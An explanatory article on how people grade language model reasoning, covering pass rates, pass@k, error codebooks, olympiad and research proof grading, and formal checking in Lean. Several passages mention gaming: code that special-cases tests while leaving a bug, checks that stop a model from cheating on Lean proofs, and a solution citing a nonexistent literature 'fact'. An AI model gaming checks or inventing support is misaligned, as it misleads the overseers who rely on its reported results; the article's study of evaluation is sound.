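# Human Grading and Error Analysis of Language Model Reasoning

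## What pass rates, graders and error categories are

In human grading of language model reasoning, qualified people read a model's whole solution to a problem, judge it, and write down what is wrong with it. (A language model is a program that produces text, including worked solutions in mathematics, physics and programming.) In error analysis, someone then sorts these remarks into named classes of mistake and counts them. The more common measure is the pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which a model's output passes a fixed check, such as a matching final answer or a set of software tests. A pass rate takes little effort to compute, and anyone with the same check can recompute it. Human grading is slow, it needs people who understand the problem, and two graders may disagree. It can still be worthwhile because a solution can reach the right result for a bad reason, or miss it through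 one slip in an otherwise good argument, and a pass rate does not distinguish these cases from other passes and failures.

### One problem marked two ways

Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, used a very small problem to explain their grading rules: what are the prime divisors of 111? The answer is 3 and 37. Suppose a model submits this (invented) solution:

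> The digits of 111 add up to 3, so 3 divides 111, and 111 = 3 × 37. The number 37 ends in 7, so it is prime. The prime divisors are 3 and 37.

Under final-answer grading, a script compares the last sentence of the solution with the reference answer and records a pass if they match. Nothing else in the solution affects the result. If the model passes 60 questions out of 100, its pass rate is 60%.

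A grader, a qualified person who reads the whole solution, will find an error in the second sentence. Although 37 is prime, ending in 7 does not make a number prime, since 27 ends in 7 and equals 3 × 9. A solution that used the same reasoning to factor 81 would stop at 3 × 27, wrongly treating 27 as prime. So the grader withholds full marks and writes a grader note, perhaps "37 is prime, but not for this reason; try dividing by 2, 3 and 5".

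The number of marks lost for the mistake depends on the marking scheme, which lists what earns or loses points on that particular problem. This solution would get two out of three under a scheme with one point for each divisor and one for showing that 37 is prime. Frieder and colleagues had no such scheme for each problem and used one five-point scale throughout. Final-answer grading marks both "8 and 6" and "3 and 6" wrong, but on the five-point scale the first gets a 2, because the model understood the question but got everything wrong, and the second gets a 3 for being partly right.

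The last step is coding, or assigning an error category to the note or the faulty passage. The coder may be the grader, another person or a language model. The claim about 37 seems to fit best under "unsupported inference", though it could also be coded as a false statement, or as a missing step, since the model never tests 37 for divisors. A codebook is meant to settle such cases with written definitions of the categories and rules for what each includes and excludes. Without one, two coders can assign the same fault to different categories, and their counts will differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

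### Pass rates over several attempts

In software the fixed check is usually a set of tests that run the program. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each and counted a program as correct if it passed them. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

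Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, a score means little without the number of attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. One could estimate it by making k attempts at each problem and seeing whether any passes, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n of attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the c attempts that passed, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

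$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. If one of four attempts passed and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs miss the successful attempt, so pass@2 is one half. When k is 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the ordinary pass rate. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which gives 7/16 in the same example, is biased.

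A high pass@k shows what a model can achieve if something can pick out the successful attempt. Software tests can do this for code, but someone given a hundred different proofs may have no way to tell which are correct.

Researchers have since applied pass@k to mathematics, where "success" normally means a correct final answer. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), for instance, uses pass@k with k up to 8 to measure whether training has expanded a model's reasoning capability. But Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) point out in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* that a lucky guess counts the same as sound reasoning, and that when the answer is a small whole number, more attempts give the model more chances to guess it.

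### The answer, the argument and the reasoning text

"Grading the reasoning" can refer to different texts. The final answer is only the end result, while the submitted argument is the full solution or proof in the model's response. Many current models also write a long reasoning text beforehand, in which they try approaches, calculate and backtrack. The user may never see this text.

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) lets a model search the literature and run mathematical software, but the model must submit its answer through a separate tool. A human grader, normally the mathematician who wrote the question, reads the submission. A script grades the model's answers to follow-up questions that have a unique solution.

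One of their problems shows how far the verdicts can diverge. It asks for a formula, for every g ≥ 2, for the number N_g of stable graphs of genus g with exactly three edges (stable graphs are labelled networks that occur in algebraic geometry). A follow-up question asks for N_3, which is 9. The model Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated the first few values correctly, then assumed without justification that N_g is a quadratic polynomial in g and based its submitted formula on that. The true formula has a cubic term and depends on the remainder when g is divided by 6. The model still earned credit for its correct answer to the follow-up question, and a reader who saw only that answer could not have known that the general argument had failed.

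The reasoning text needs more caution, because it may not record how the model arrived at its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested this by taking solutions in which a model had answered correctly, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis or inserting a mistake that implied the opposite answer, and checking whether the answer changed. It concludes that, on the tasks tested, models often settle on an answer before writing the reasoning that appears to lead to it. This matters little when grading submitted arguments, because a proof's validity does not depend on how it was produced, but it weakens any claim that an error in the reasoning text caused the wrong answer.

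Some measures try to score the answer and the reasoning together. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines CoT-Pass@k, which uses the formula above but counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. If six attempts out of ten have the right answer and three of those six reason soundly, pass@1 is 60% and CoT-Pass@1 is 30%. In practice, a language model grades the reasoning instead of a person. Taşaltı and colleagues tested three such graders on 720 correct solutions. The graders accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% after the researchers changed a number in the middle of each solution but left the answer alone. A measure that relies on such graders can therefore mostly reflect whether the answers are correct, even if it is defined to include reasoning.

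### Where error categories come from

Teachers knew that pupils could reach right answers by wrong reasoning long before language models existed. Erlwanger (1973), in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, interviewed a twelve-year-old who was advancing faster than most of his class through a programme of individual study. To pass a unit, Benny had to match at least 80% of the answers in a key. He placed the decimal point by adding up the decimal places in the numbers he was given. This rule is correct for multiplication and gave him 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, but he also used it for addition and got 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.07. The key could also reject correct answers, and Benny complained of losing marks for writing 2/4 where it had 1/2. The interviews found a stable wrong rule behind a good test record, though one pupil cannot show how common such cases are. By the end of the 1970s, researchers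 in mathematics education were sorting pupils' errors by cause, with categories such as difficulties with language or with spatial information. Most categories now used for language models describe the error in the written text and leave its cause open, which seems wise given the doubts about reasoning text.

Translation companies began adopting fixed error lists in the late 1990s in response to a different complaint, that reviewers' opinions of a translation were largely matters of taste. The LISA QA Model had 25 error types, and SAE J2450, a standard for car service manuals, had seven. Reviewers marked each error, ranked its severity and added up a score. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, replaced the competing lists with a shared vocabulary of 114 issue types, arranged as a tree so that users could pick the branches they needed. A broad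 check might use only "accuracy" and "fluency", while a developer diagnosing a translation system would use the subtypes. They advised against using more categories than the task needs, partly because evaluators find fine distinctions harder to make.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) was the largest test of MQM up to that time. Three professional translators read each segment of text, highlighted every error, up to five, and gave each a category and severity. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. For Chinese to English, the professionals using MQM placed one of the human translations second of ten entries, behind only another human translation. Crowd workers had earlier placed the same translation last of the nine entries they ranked.

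That reversal seems to come mostly from having qualified readers rather than from the error categories. When Freitag and colleagues had professionals rate the same texts on a plain scale from 0 to 6, they also rated the human translations highest. The marked errors show where each translation went wrong and how badly. *CHORUS* (2026), a study of software for professional translators, reports that MQM is still widely used, and W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* is updating it for generative AI.

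Frieder and colleagues used both ratings and error codes to evaluate ChatGPT's mathematics. They assembled 709 prompts, ranging from school algebra to graduate textbook exercises and olympiad problems, and produced 1,636 ratings by hand. The assessors were co-authors whose mathematics qualifications ran from a master's degree to a professorship. Each record holds the prompt, the output, a rating from 1 to 5, any error codes and an optional comment that serves as a grader note.

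In one record, the prompt asked ChatGPT to prove that if two sets A and B are compact, so is A + B, the set of all sums of a member of A and a member of B. (In the plane, "compact" means closed and bounded.) ChatGPT replied that the statement was false and offered as a counterexample two line segments whose sum is a filled square. A filled square is compact, so the example supports the statement instead of refuting it. The assessor gave the reply a 2, wrote that the set "actually *is* compact", and attached three codes, for badly wrong or vague statements, a missing proof step and an unsupported inference. Final-answer grading can't be applied here because a proof has no final answer to match.

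The instructions to the assessors amount to a short codebook:

| Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Missing information | Gives only 3 as a prime divisor of 111 |
| e2 | A few wrong or vague statements | Lists 2, 3, 5 "and some other numbers" as the prime divisors of 30030 |
| e3 | Many wrong or very vague statements | Lists 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 15 as the prime divisors of 30030 |
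| e4 | Wrong computation | An arithmetical slip |
| e5 | Faulty logic, always with a subtype | Claims that B follows from A when it does not |
| e6 | Breaking the rules of the problem | Adds odd numbers in a puzzle that allows only even ones |

The subtypes of e5 are an irrelevant proof goal, a missing step, an overlooked edge case, an unsupported inference and a circular argument. Assessors could not use e5 without a subtype, because "faulty logic" alone was considered too vague. They had to give at least one error code with any rating from 2 to 4 and none with a 5, so the invented solution about 111 could earn at most a 4. Separate warning codes covered problems of presentation, such as rambling or changing the notation.

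The codebook doesn't define where "a few" wrong statements become "many". It also puts one of its examples in the wrong category because its reference answer is wrong. It lists the prime divisors of 30030 as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, omitting 13, and so labels the answer "2, 3, 5, 7, 13" as e2, a wrong statement. But 13 does divide 30030, and the answer's only fault is the missing 11, which belongs under e1.

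The error codes still revealed a change that barely showed in the ratings. Frieder and colleagues reworded the prompt for 24 olympiad problems, telling ChatGPT to work step by step or stating the task more explicitly. The average rating rose only slightly, but wrong statements and wrong computations became less frequent and errors of logic more frequent. With so few problems, this is only suggestive, especially as a single assessor usually judged each output. A second assessor reviewed fewer than ten ratings from each dataset, and the researchers reported no measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Practice has since moved from single annotators towards panels of specialists, through *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which graded full olympiad solutions, to projects such as First Proof, where experts referee proofs of research-level problems.

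## What a pass rate leaves out

Final-answer grading measures how often a model's answers are right. The rate of valid solutions also depends on how many of those right answers come with valid reasoning. If a is the rate of correct answers and v is the share of correct answers whose reasoning is valid, then

$$\text{rate of valid solutions} = a \times v$$

In the earlier example of ten attempts with six right answers and three sound arguments, a is 0.6, v is 0.5 and the product is 0.3. A script can measure a, but someone has to read solutions to estimate v.

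A ranking by a alone can put the wrong model first. Take two invented models:

| Model | a | v | a × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.595 |

B leads A by 5 percentage points on final answers but trails by 12.5 on valid solutions. To stay ahead on valid solutions, B would need a v above 0.72/0.85, or about 0.85. The order flips whenever v_A/v_B is larger than a_B/a_A, so a small difference in v can reverse a small lead in final answers. If every model had the same v, ranking by pass rate would give the same order as ranking by valid solutions.

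The problem gets worse as models improve, because their pass rates approach 100%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both AIME and HMMT, two school competitions with numerical answers. Final answers to such problems can no longer distinguish between strong and very strong models near that level.

### Right answers and valid proofs

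*Proof or Bluff?* gave an early indication of how different the two kinds of score could be. Its researchers began testing reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad within hours of their release. They eventually tested eleven models, giving each four attempts at every problem. Two judges independently marked each solution out of seven, using marking schemes the team had built from solutions discussed in online forums. The judges had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one.

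The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and seven of the eleven models averaged 2 or less. Only one of the 168 solutions from those seven models earned full marks. Yet leading models of the time were matching top human competitors in contests that check only numerical answers.

The judges noticed that models often found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the stable graphs described earlier. This habit helps explain the contrast, because it is a decent strategy when only the final number is graded but earns little credit in a proof. But the olympiad problems were also harder than those in the numerical contests. Some of the drop in scores would have appeared under any kind of marking, so the drop does not measure v.

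These results are now history. Later in 2025, the first *MathArena* (2025) paper still put the top models below 40% on the proofs of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2026 US olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* reports 98.2% for GPT-5.5 and 95.2% for GPT-5.4, after a jury of language models proposed marks and people reviewed every solution. (It gives the best score by a model released before the 2025 contest as just below 5%. That seems to leave out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which *Proof or Bluff?* counts as available before the problems became public and which scored about 25%.)

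Large differences between models remained, and they did not follow the order of the final-answer scores:

| Model | Final-answer competitions | 2026 US olympiad proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on answers but finished 21 points behind it on proofs. The ranking of Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro also reversed. However, the two columns come from different problems, and dividing one by the other would give GPT-5.5 a v above 1, which is impossible. There were also only six olympiad problems, and *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that proof sets this small can track the field's progress but cannot reliably compare models.

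Estimating v properly requires both proofs and final answers for the same problems. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected both as part of *The Open Proof Corpus*, in which 13 judges labelled 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. For 112 problems with final answers, they kept only solutions that reached the right answer, letting the model retry if necessary, and had the judges check the argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

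Dekoninck and colleagues also describe 59.5% as the share of o3's answers that contained a correct proof. This figure is apparently the product a × v, although the wording suggests v, because a v of 0.595 would mean that o3 lost about 40% of its accuracy. If so, v was roughly 0.7 for o3 and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the same as for the invented models B and A.

Judges' errors cannot easily explain a gap this large. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p of about 5%. Random errors at that rate would shrink the gap slightly, turning true values of 0.90 and 0.70 into measured values of 0.86 and 0.68.

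The retries are a more serious complication because they give too much weight to problems that the model rarely solves. If the model's reasoning is also worse on those problems, the estimate of v comes out too low. Suppose a model always answers one problem correctly with valid reasoning, but gets the right answer to a second in only one attempt out of five, and half of those right answers have valid reasoning. Its a is 0.6, and 55% of its attempts are valid solutions, so v is 0.55/0.6, or about 0.92. A researcher who retries until each problem has one right answer, and then averages over the problems, gets a v of 0.75. It is unclear how much this affected the figures for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

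A pass rate also counts all failures the same, although a confident false proof can do more harm than an admission that the model could not solve the problem. Dekoninck and colleagues found such an admission in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. All but five of those came from o3, which gave the least reliable proofs for its correct answers of the three models.

MathArena tests this behaviour more directly by altering theorems from recent papers until they are false and asking models to prove them. In 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof in 71.7% of cases, compared with only 16.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models scored much closer together on research questions with a final answer, at 74.1% and 66.4% respectively.

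### Valid proofs of the wrong problem

A valid argument can still fail to answer the question. In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini model, on 700 conjectures marked as open in a database of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) gives a full account of the responses, including the failures.

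Aletheia's own checking step for proofs in ordinary language marked 212 of the 700 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians then read those 212 and could not give a clear verdict on 12. They judged 137 of the other 200 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 addressed the problem Erdős intended. The other 50 relied on an interpretation that missed his point and often made the problem trivial.

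The formula a × v doesn't account for whether a valid candidate answers the intended question. About 31.5% of the 200 candidates were valid, and about 21% of those answered the intended question, so 6.5% of all candidates did both. A grader who checked each step but not the interpretation of the problem would have reported a success rate almost five times too high.

Much of the trouble arose because the team posed the problems without the definitions used on the database's website, so Aletheia often read a technical term in a different but legitimate sense. "Convolution", for instance, can mean additive or Dirichlet convolution. It would be unfair to count all 50 cases as failures of reasoning, and a grader can note which ones came from a different reading of a term.

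Only four of the 13 successes seemed to be new, and two of those solved just part of a problem. In five others, Aletheia found that a solution already existed in the literature, and in the remaining four it produced a solution that people later found in print. The count of new results had earlier stood at nine. Feng and colleagues say the longest and hardest step was the final investigation of earlier literature and intended meaning, rather than checking whether the proofs were correct.

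Graders also sometimes disagreed about whether a solution was correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, which used "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences" at an important step without giving details. Four accepted this as sufficiently standard, and the fifth marked the proof incorrect. They still disagreed after discussing it, and the team published a solution from another run instead. So v depends partly on how much detail the graders demand, and two studies with different standards could report different values for the same solutions.

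### Correct work marked wrong

A right answer with a bad argument, or a valid proof of the wrong problem, can make a model look better than it is, while errors in a benchmark's own materials usually make it look worse. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics and checks their final answers automatically. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. The check first marked several correct answers wrong because the physicists' own solutions contained mistakes, which the model had found. With 50 problems, each wrong reference answer can lower a model's score by two percentage points.

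*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Experts re-graded model answers on six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all six, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. Errors in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases the experts audited. The researchers conclude that, because of such flaws, scores substantially understate how well frontier models solve well-posed problems with definite answers. The size of the correction is harder to determine because the researchers removed the flawed questions from four of the benchmarks, so the scores before and after are for different sets of questions.

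Some arithmetic shows why this matters more for strong models. Suppose that the reference answer is wrong on a share e of the problems, that it then rejects every correct answer, and that no wrong answer happens to match it. A model whose true accuracy is a will get a measured score of a(1 − e). The share of its recorded failures that are really the benchmark's fault is

$$\frac{ae}{1 - a(1-e)}$$

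If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, then about 5% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct for a model that is right half the time, and about 71% are for a model that is right 98% of the time. The reference answer is therefore a reasonable guide to what went wrong when a weak model fails, but an expert should probably check it first when the model is very strong.

A corrected answer key still yields only a pass rate. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing and extending theoretical physics research, argues that numerical agreement does not by itself establish that an analytical argument is valid. In its experiments, models completed many local derivations, but calculation errors and missing arguments kept them from complete solutions. The 49 correct answers on *TheoPhysEval* are strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can get research calculations right, but they don't show how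 many of its derivations a physicist would accept as written.

### Code that passes its tests

In software, a pass rate is the share of tasks on which the program passes its tests. Suppose a project has a bug in the way it reads dates, and the tests try three dates that used to fail. A model could make all three pass by adding a special case for each and leaving the bug in place. It could also fix the bug by pasting in 200 lines that duplicate an existing function. Both changes would pass the tests. A maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the project, would probably reject the first because it is wrong and the second because it makes the code harder to maintain.

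METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed code that had passed testing and found much of it unfit to merge into the project. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, has a benchmark called FrontierCode 2.0 that grades a model's change on whether a maintainer would merge it.

Merging requires more than valid reasoning, since maintainers also care about readability, documentation and the project's conventions. The gap between the test score and the merge rate is therefore not a direct estimate of 1 − v. Mathematicians similarly distinguish correct proofs from well-written ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports, separately from correctness, that judges of the 2026 US olympiad solutions consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models.

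### The case for pass rates

Despite these faults, a pass rate takes little work to produce, is repeatable, and allows fair comparison across models. A script can mark thousands of answers within minutes and apply the same standard to next year's models. Human grading is slower and has to be repeated for every new model. Dekoninck and colleagues needed 13 judges and four weeks for about 5,000 verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", even with automatic summaries that sped up the work by flagging possible problems. The mathematician Lauren Williams, quoted in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, called grading AI-written solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

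The low cost also makes it practical to use enough questions for a precise score. A model that gets 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a five-point difference from another model is probably real. Scores on six olympiad problems are far less precise. The statistical test in *Proof or Bluff?* could separate the four best models from most of the others, but could not rank the models within either group.

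It would be a mistake, though, to treat the pass rate as a good stand-in for proof quality, since Schmitt and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.51 between final-answer and proof scores on IMProofBench. A sensible compromise is to measure a on a large set and have graders read a random sample of the correct answers to estimate v. The standard error of the product is roughly

$$\sqrt{(v \cdot s_a)^2 + (a \cdot s_v)^2}$$

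where s_a and s_v are the standard errors of the two estimates. With 1,000 questions and 100 graded solutions for each model, the invented model A would score 0.72 with a standard error of about 0.027, and B would score 0.595 with a standard error of about 0.040. The difference between them is then about 2.6 times its own standard error. A hundred readings per model would usually be enough to expose the reversal, provided the graders are reliable. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample of readings, so further effort should go into grading more solutions before adding more questions.

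### Formal proof

Another way to deal with v in mathematics is to require proofs that a machine can check. A proof assistant such as Lean has a precise language for statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Any proof the kernel accepts is valid, so v is 1 for accepted proofs, and a pass rate again measures what people want to know about correctness.

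Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used this method to build a benchmark from 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. For each one, a model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. No reference answers existed for these conjectures, and grading does not require them.

The checking procedure has to prevent a model from cheating. A program called Comparator compiles each submission in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly the statement on file, and replays the proof through Lean's kernel. It rejects any proof that relies on axioms beyond Lean's standard three. These checks stop a model from proving a similar but easier theorem, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or inserting a placeholder where the hard step should be.

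Given one attempt and a $300 budget per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models resolved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, 2026, including solutions from outside the benchmark's own runs. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

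A reader still has to judge whether the Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. Fifty of the benchmark's statements come from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains, and an automatic translation pipeline produced the other 18. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, reviewed each of those 18 and chose between versions where the library offered several. Some problems have no single correct version. Problem 741, from an earlier project, concerns the "density" of a set of numbers. An AI agent disproved it under one definition of density and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. Lean can verify both results, but it can't be used to determine which definition Erdős had in mind.

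Problem 75 from the Aletheia study is a harder case because the source was wrong. One version is to find a graph, a network of points and links, that needs uncountably many colours if linked points must differ, even though every finite piece contains a large set of points with no links between them. Erdős's 1995 paper mistakenly left out the condition that the graph have only ℵ₁ points (the smallest uncountable size), and the database copied the paper accurately. Aletheia answered the problem as printed, with a much larger graph.

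Its argument also had an invalid step, which the mathematicians repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom about infinite sets. Lean would have caught the invalid step but not the missing condition, because even a faithful translation of the printed problem would have left it out.

Failed attempts also need to be read, because the score alone does not show whether a model had no useful idea or had a correct argument that it could not express in Lean. GPT-6 Astra's other 66 attempts in the main run reached the spending limit without a verified proof. Correct arguments may often fail this way, because an argument often relies on published results that are missing from Lean's library, and the model must then formalize them itself. Adamczewski and Bloom say that scores may therefore substantially understate mathematical ability. They also point out that their benchmark gives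 no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, even though mathematicians might regard such a result as settling the question.

The kernel also does not assess what a proof contributes. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 six times across the main run and further attempts. Lean accepted all six disproofs, but Adamczewski and Bloom had to read them to form the preliminary view that they contained three distinct arguments.

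## What graders are asked to record

A grader can record anything from one word to several pages about a solution, and whoever sets up the grading has to choose how much before it starts. A proof with a single unproved step fails if the only options are "correct" and "incorrect", but it might earn five points out of seven under a marking scheme, and a journal referee might ask for minor revisions. Using only the two labels, as the Open Proof Corpus does, gives the share of valid proofs directly, but it doesn't distinguish a proof that needs one more line from a nonsensical one.

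### Points and marking schemes

Mathematics contests usually give points for partial progress. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) applied the 0-to-7 scale of the major olympiads to proofs by language models. Their dataset, ProofBench, covers 145 problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025. The models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, for a total of 435. The five graders had experience at national olympiads or at the level of the Putnam, a North American university contest.

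A score from 0 to 7 means little until the graders agree on what earns each point. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a marking scheme for each problem, using the problem and its reference solutions. Each draft also listed trivial remarks that earn no points. Experts rated such drafts while the team was refining the method, and they considered about 85% of the final schemes reasonable and of high quality. They thought less of the schemes for the other roughly 22 problems, which cover about 65 proofs.

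The scheme for problem 2 of the 2025 US olympiad shows what graders had to work with. A polynomial P of degree n has no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term, and every real polynomial of a certain smaller degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root. The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and looks for a contradiction:

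| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to the case n = k + 1 | 1 |
| Remove each root in turn to get n polynomials. Each has a zero coefficient in one of n − 2 inner positions, so two of them share a position | 2 |
| Deduce that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots | 2 |

A solution that stops after the second step gets 3 points, and one with a flawed proof of the last step gets at most 5. A solution loses one point for a minor gap, such as never using the fact that two of the roots differ. Checking specific examples or merely stating a theorem earns no points.

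Without the scheme, a grader who thinks the last step matters most might give that second solution a 2, and the scale alone would not rule that out. Ma and colleagues describe consistent grading as a central challenge of the project. Their clearest measurements of the scheme's effect come from using language models as graders. With only the problem, the proof and general instructions, o3 gave scores that differed from the experts' by 1.68 points on average. Adding the marking scheme reduced the difference to 1.07. For GPT-5, it fell from 1.71 to 1.02. Much of the original error came from scoring too high, since o3's scores were on average 0.92 points too high without a scheme and 0.38 too low with one.

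A reference solution alone helped o3 less, leaving a difference of 1.33. This makes sense, because a grader can know a complete proof without knowing what an incomplete one is worth. The comparison somewhat favours the schemes, since the experts had graded with them too. A model given the same schemes could match the experts by following the same rules, without understanding the proof any better. Human graders may also depend on a scheme less than o3 does.

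A grading scheme based on known solutions can be unfair to a proof that takes a different approach, so Ma and colleagues told their experts to use the scheme as a detailed reference and to credit valid alternatives. The experts also practised together before the main grading to agree on how to treat unusual cases. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert graded, the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. This is a fairly loose test, because a 5 and a 6 count as agreement even if one grader thinks an important step is flawed and the other sees only a small gap.

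### Verdicts borrowed from journals

Research problems are harder to fit into a grading scheme because nobody knows in advance what a good solution will look like. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, began in February 2026 by releasing ten unpublished research problems for anyone to try with AI. Participants discussed the results on a message board, and there was no formal grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers soon found that some solutions were almost impossible to check. They recruited referees for the next round. Nature described that round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

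*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the design and results in full. Mathematicians from ten fields each contributed a problem that they had solved but not published, with a proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, they wrote down what was new in their argument, how it worked and how hard they thought the problem was. Another expert checked each human solution. The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times, checks its work and assembles the result. Errors at OpenAI's end stopped one harness from answering problem 6, so there were 39 solutions to grade instead of 40.

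The problem authors suggested referees from their own fields, and the organisers signed up three for each problem, 30 in all. The referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. Every solution carried the name of an animal, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only the editors knew which system had written it. Each solution went to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees gave most weight to correctness but also commented on novelty, exposition and citations. An editorial board then read their reports and settled on one of four verdicts:

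| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that nobody can clearly salvage | 19 |

A solution passed if it received either of the top two verdicts. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and they covered seven of the ten problems.

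The line between minor and major revisions therefore decided who passed, and some referees asked the editors where it lay. The editors gave a test for any solution containing a mathematical error or gap. If the referee would be confident enough in a fix by a mathematician who knows the field that it wouldn't need review, the solution needs minor revisions. Otherwise, it needs major revisions.

This test does not depend on the length of the correction. A solution that leaves out two pages of routine calculation might need only minor revisions, because any expert could fill them in, but a single sentence can be a much more serious problem. In problem 8, one system's solution relied on a "fact" attributed to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but it was not in the literature, and they agreed that proving it would take substantial work. The editors rejected the solution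 after the referees had debated whether major revisions would be enough.

The test also fits the way mathematicians might use such a proof, since a solution that passes needs no second round of refereeing. Its weakness is that it relies on the referee's confidence in an imaginary colleague. A cautious referee will fail solutions that a bolder one would pass. Scientific American called the threshold somewhat murky and reported ranges of six to seven problems for the best system and four to five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The editors' verdicts give six and five:

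| System | Main model | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject | Passed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

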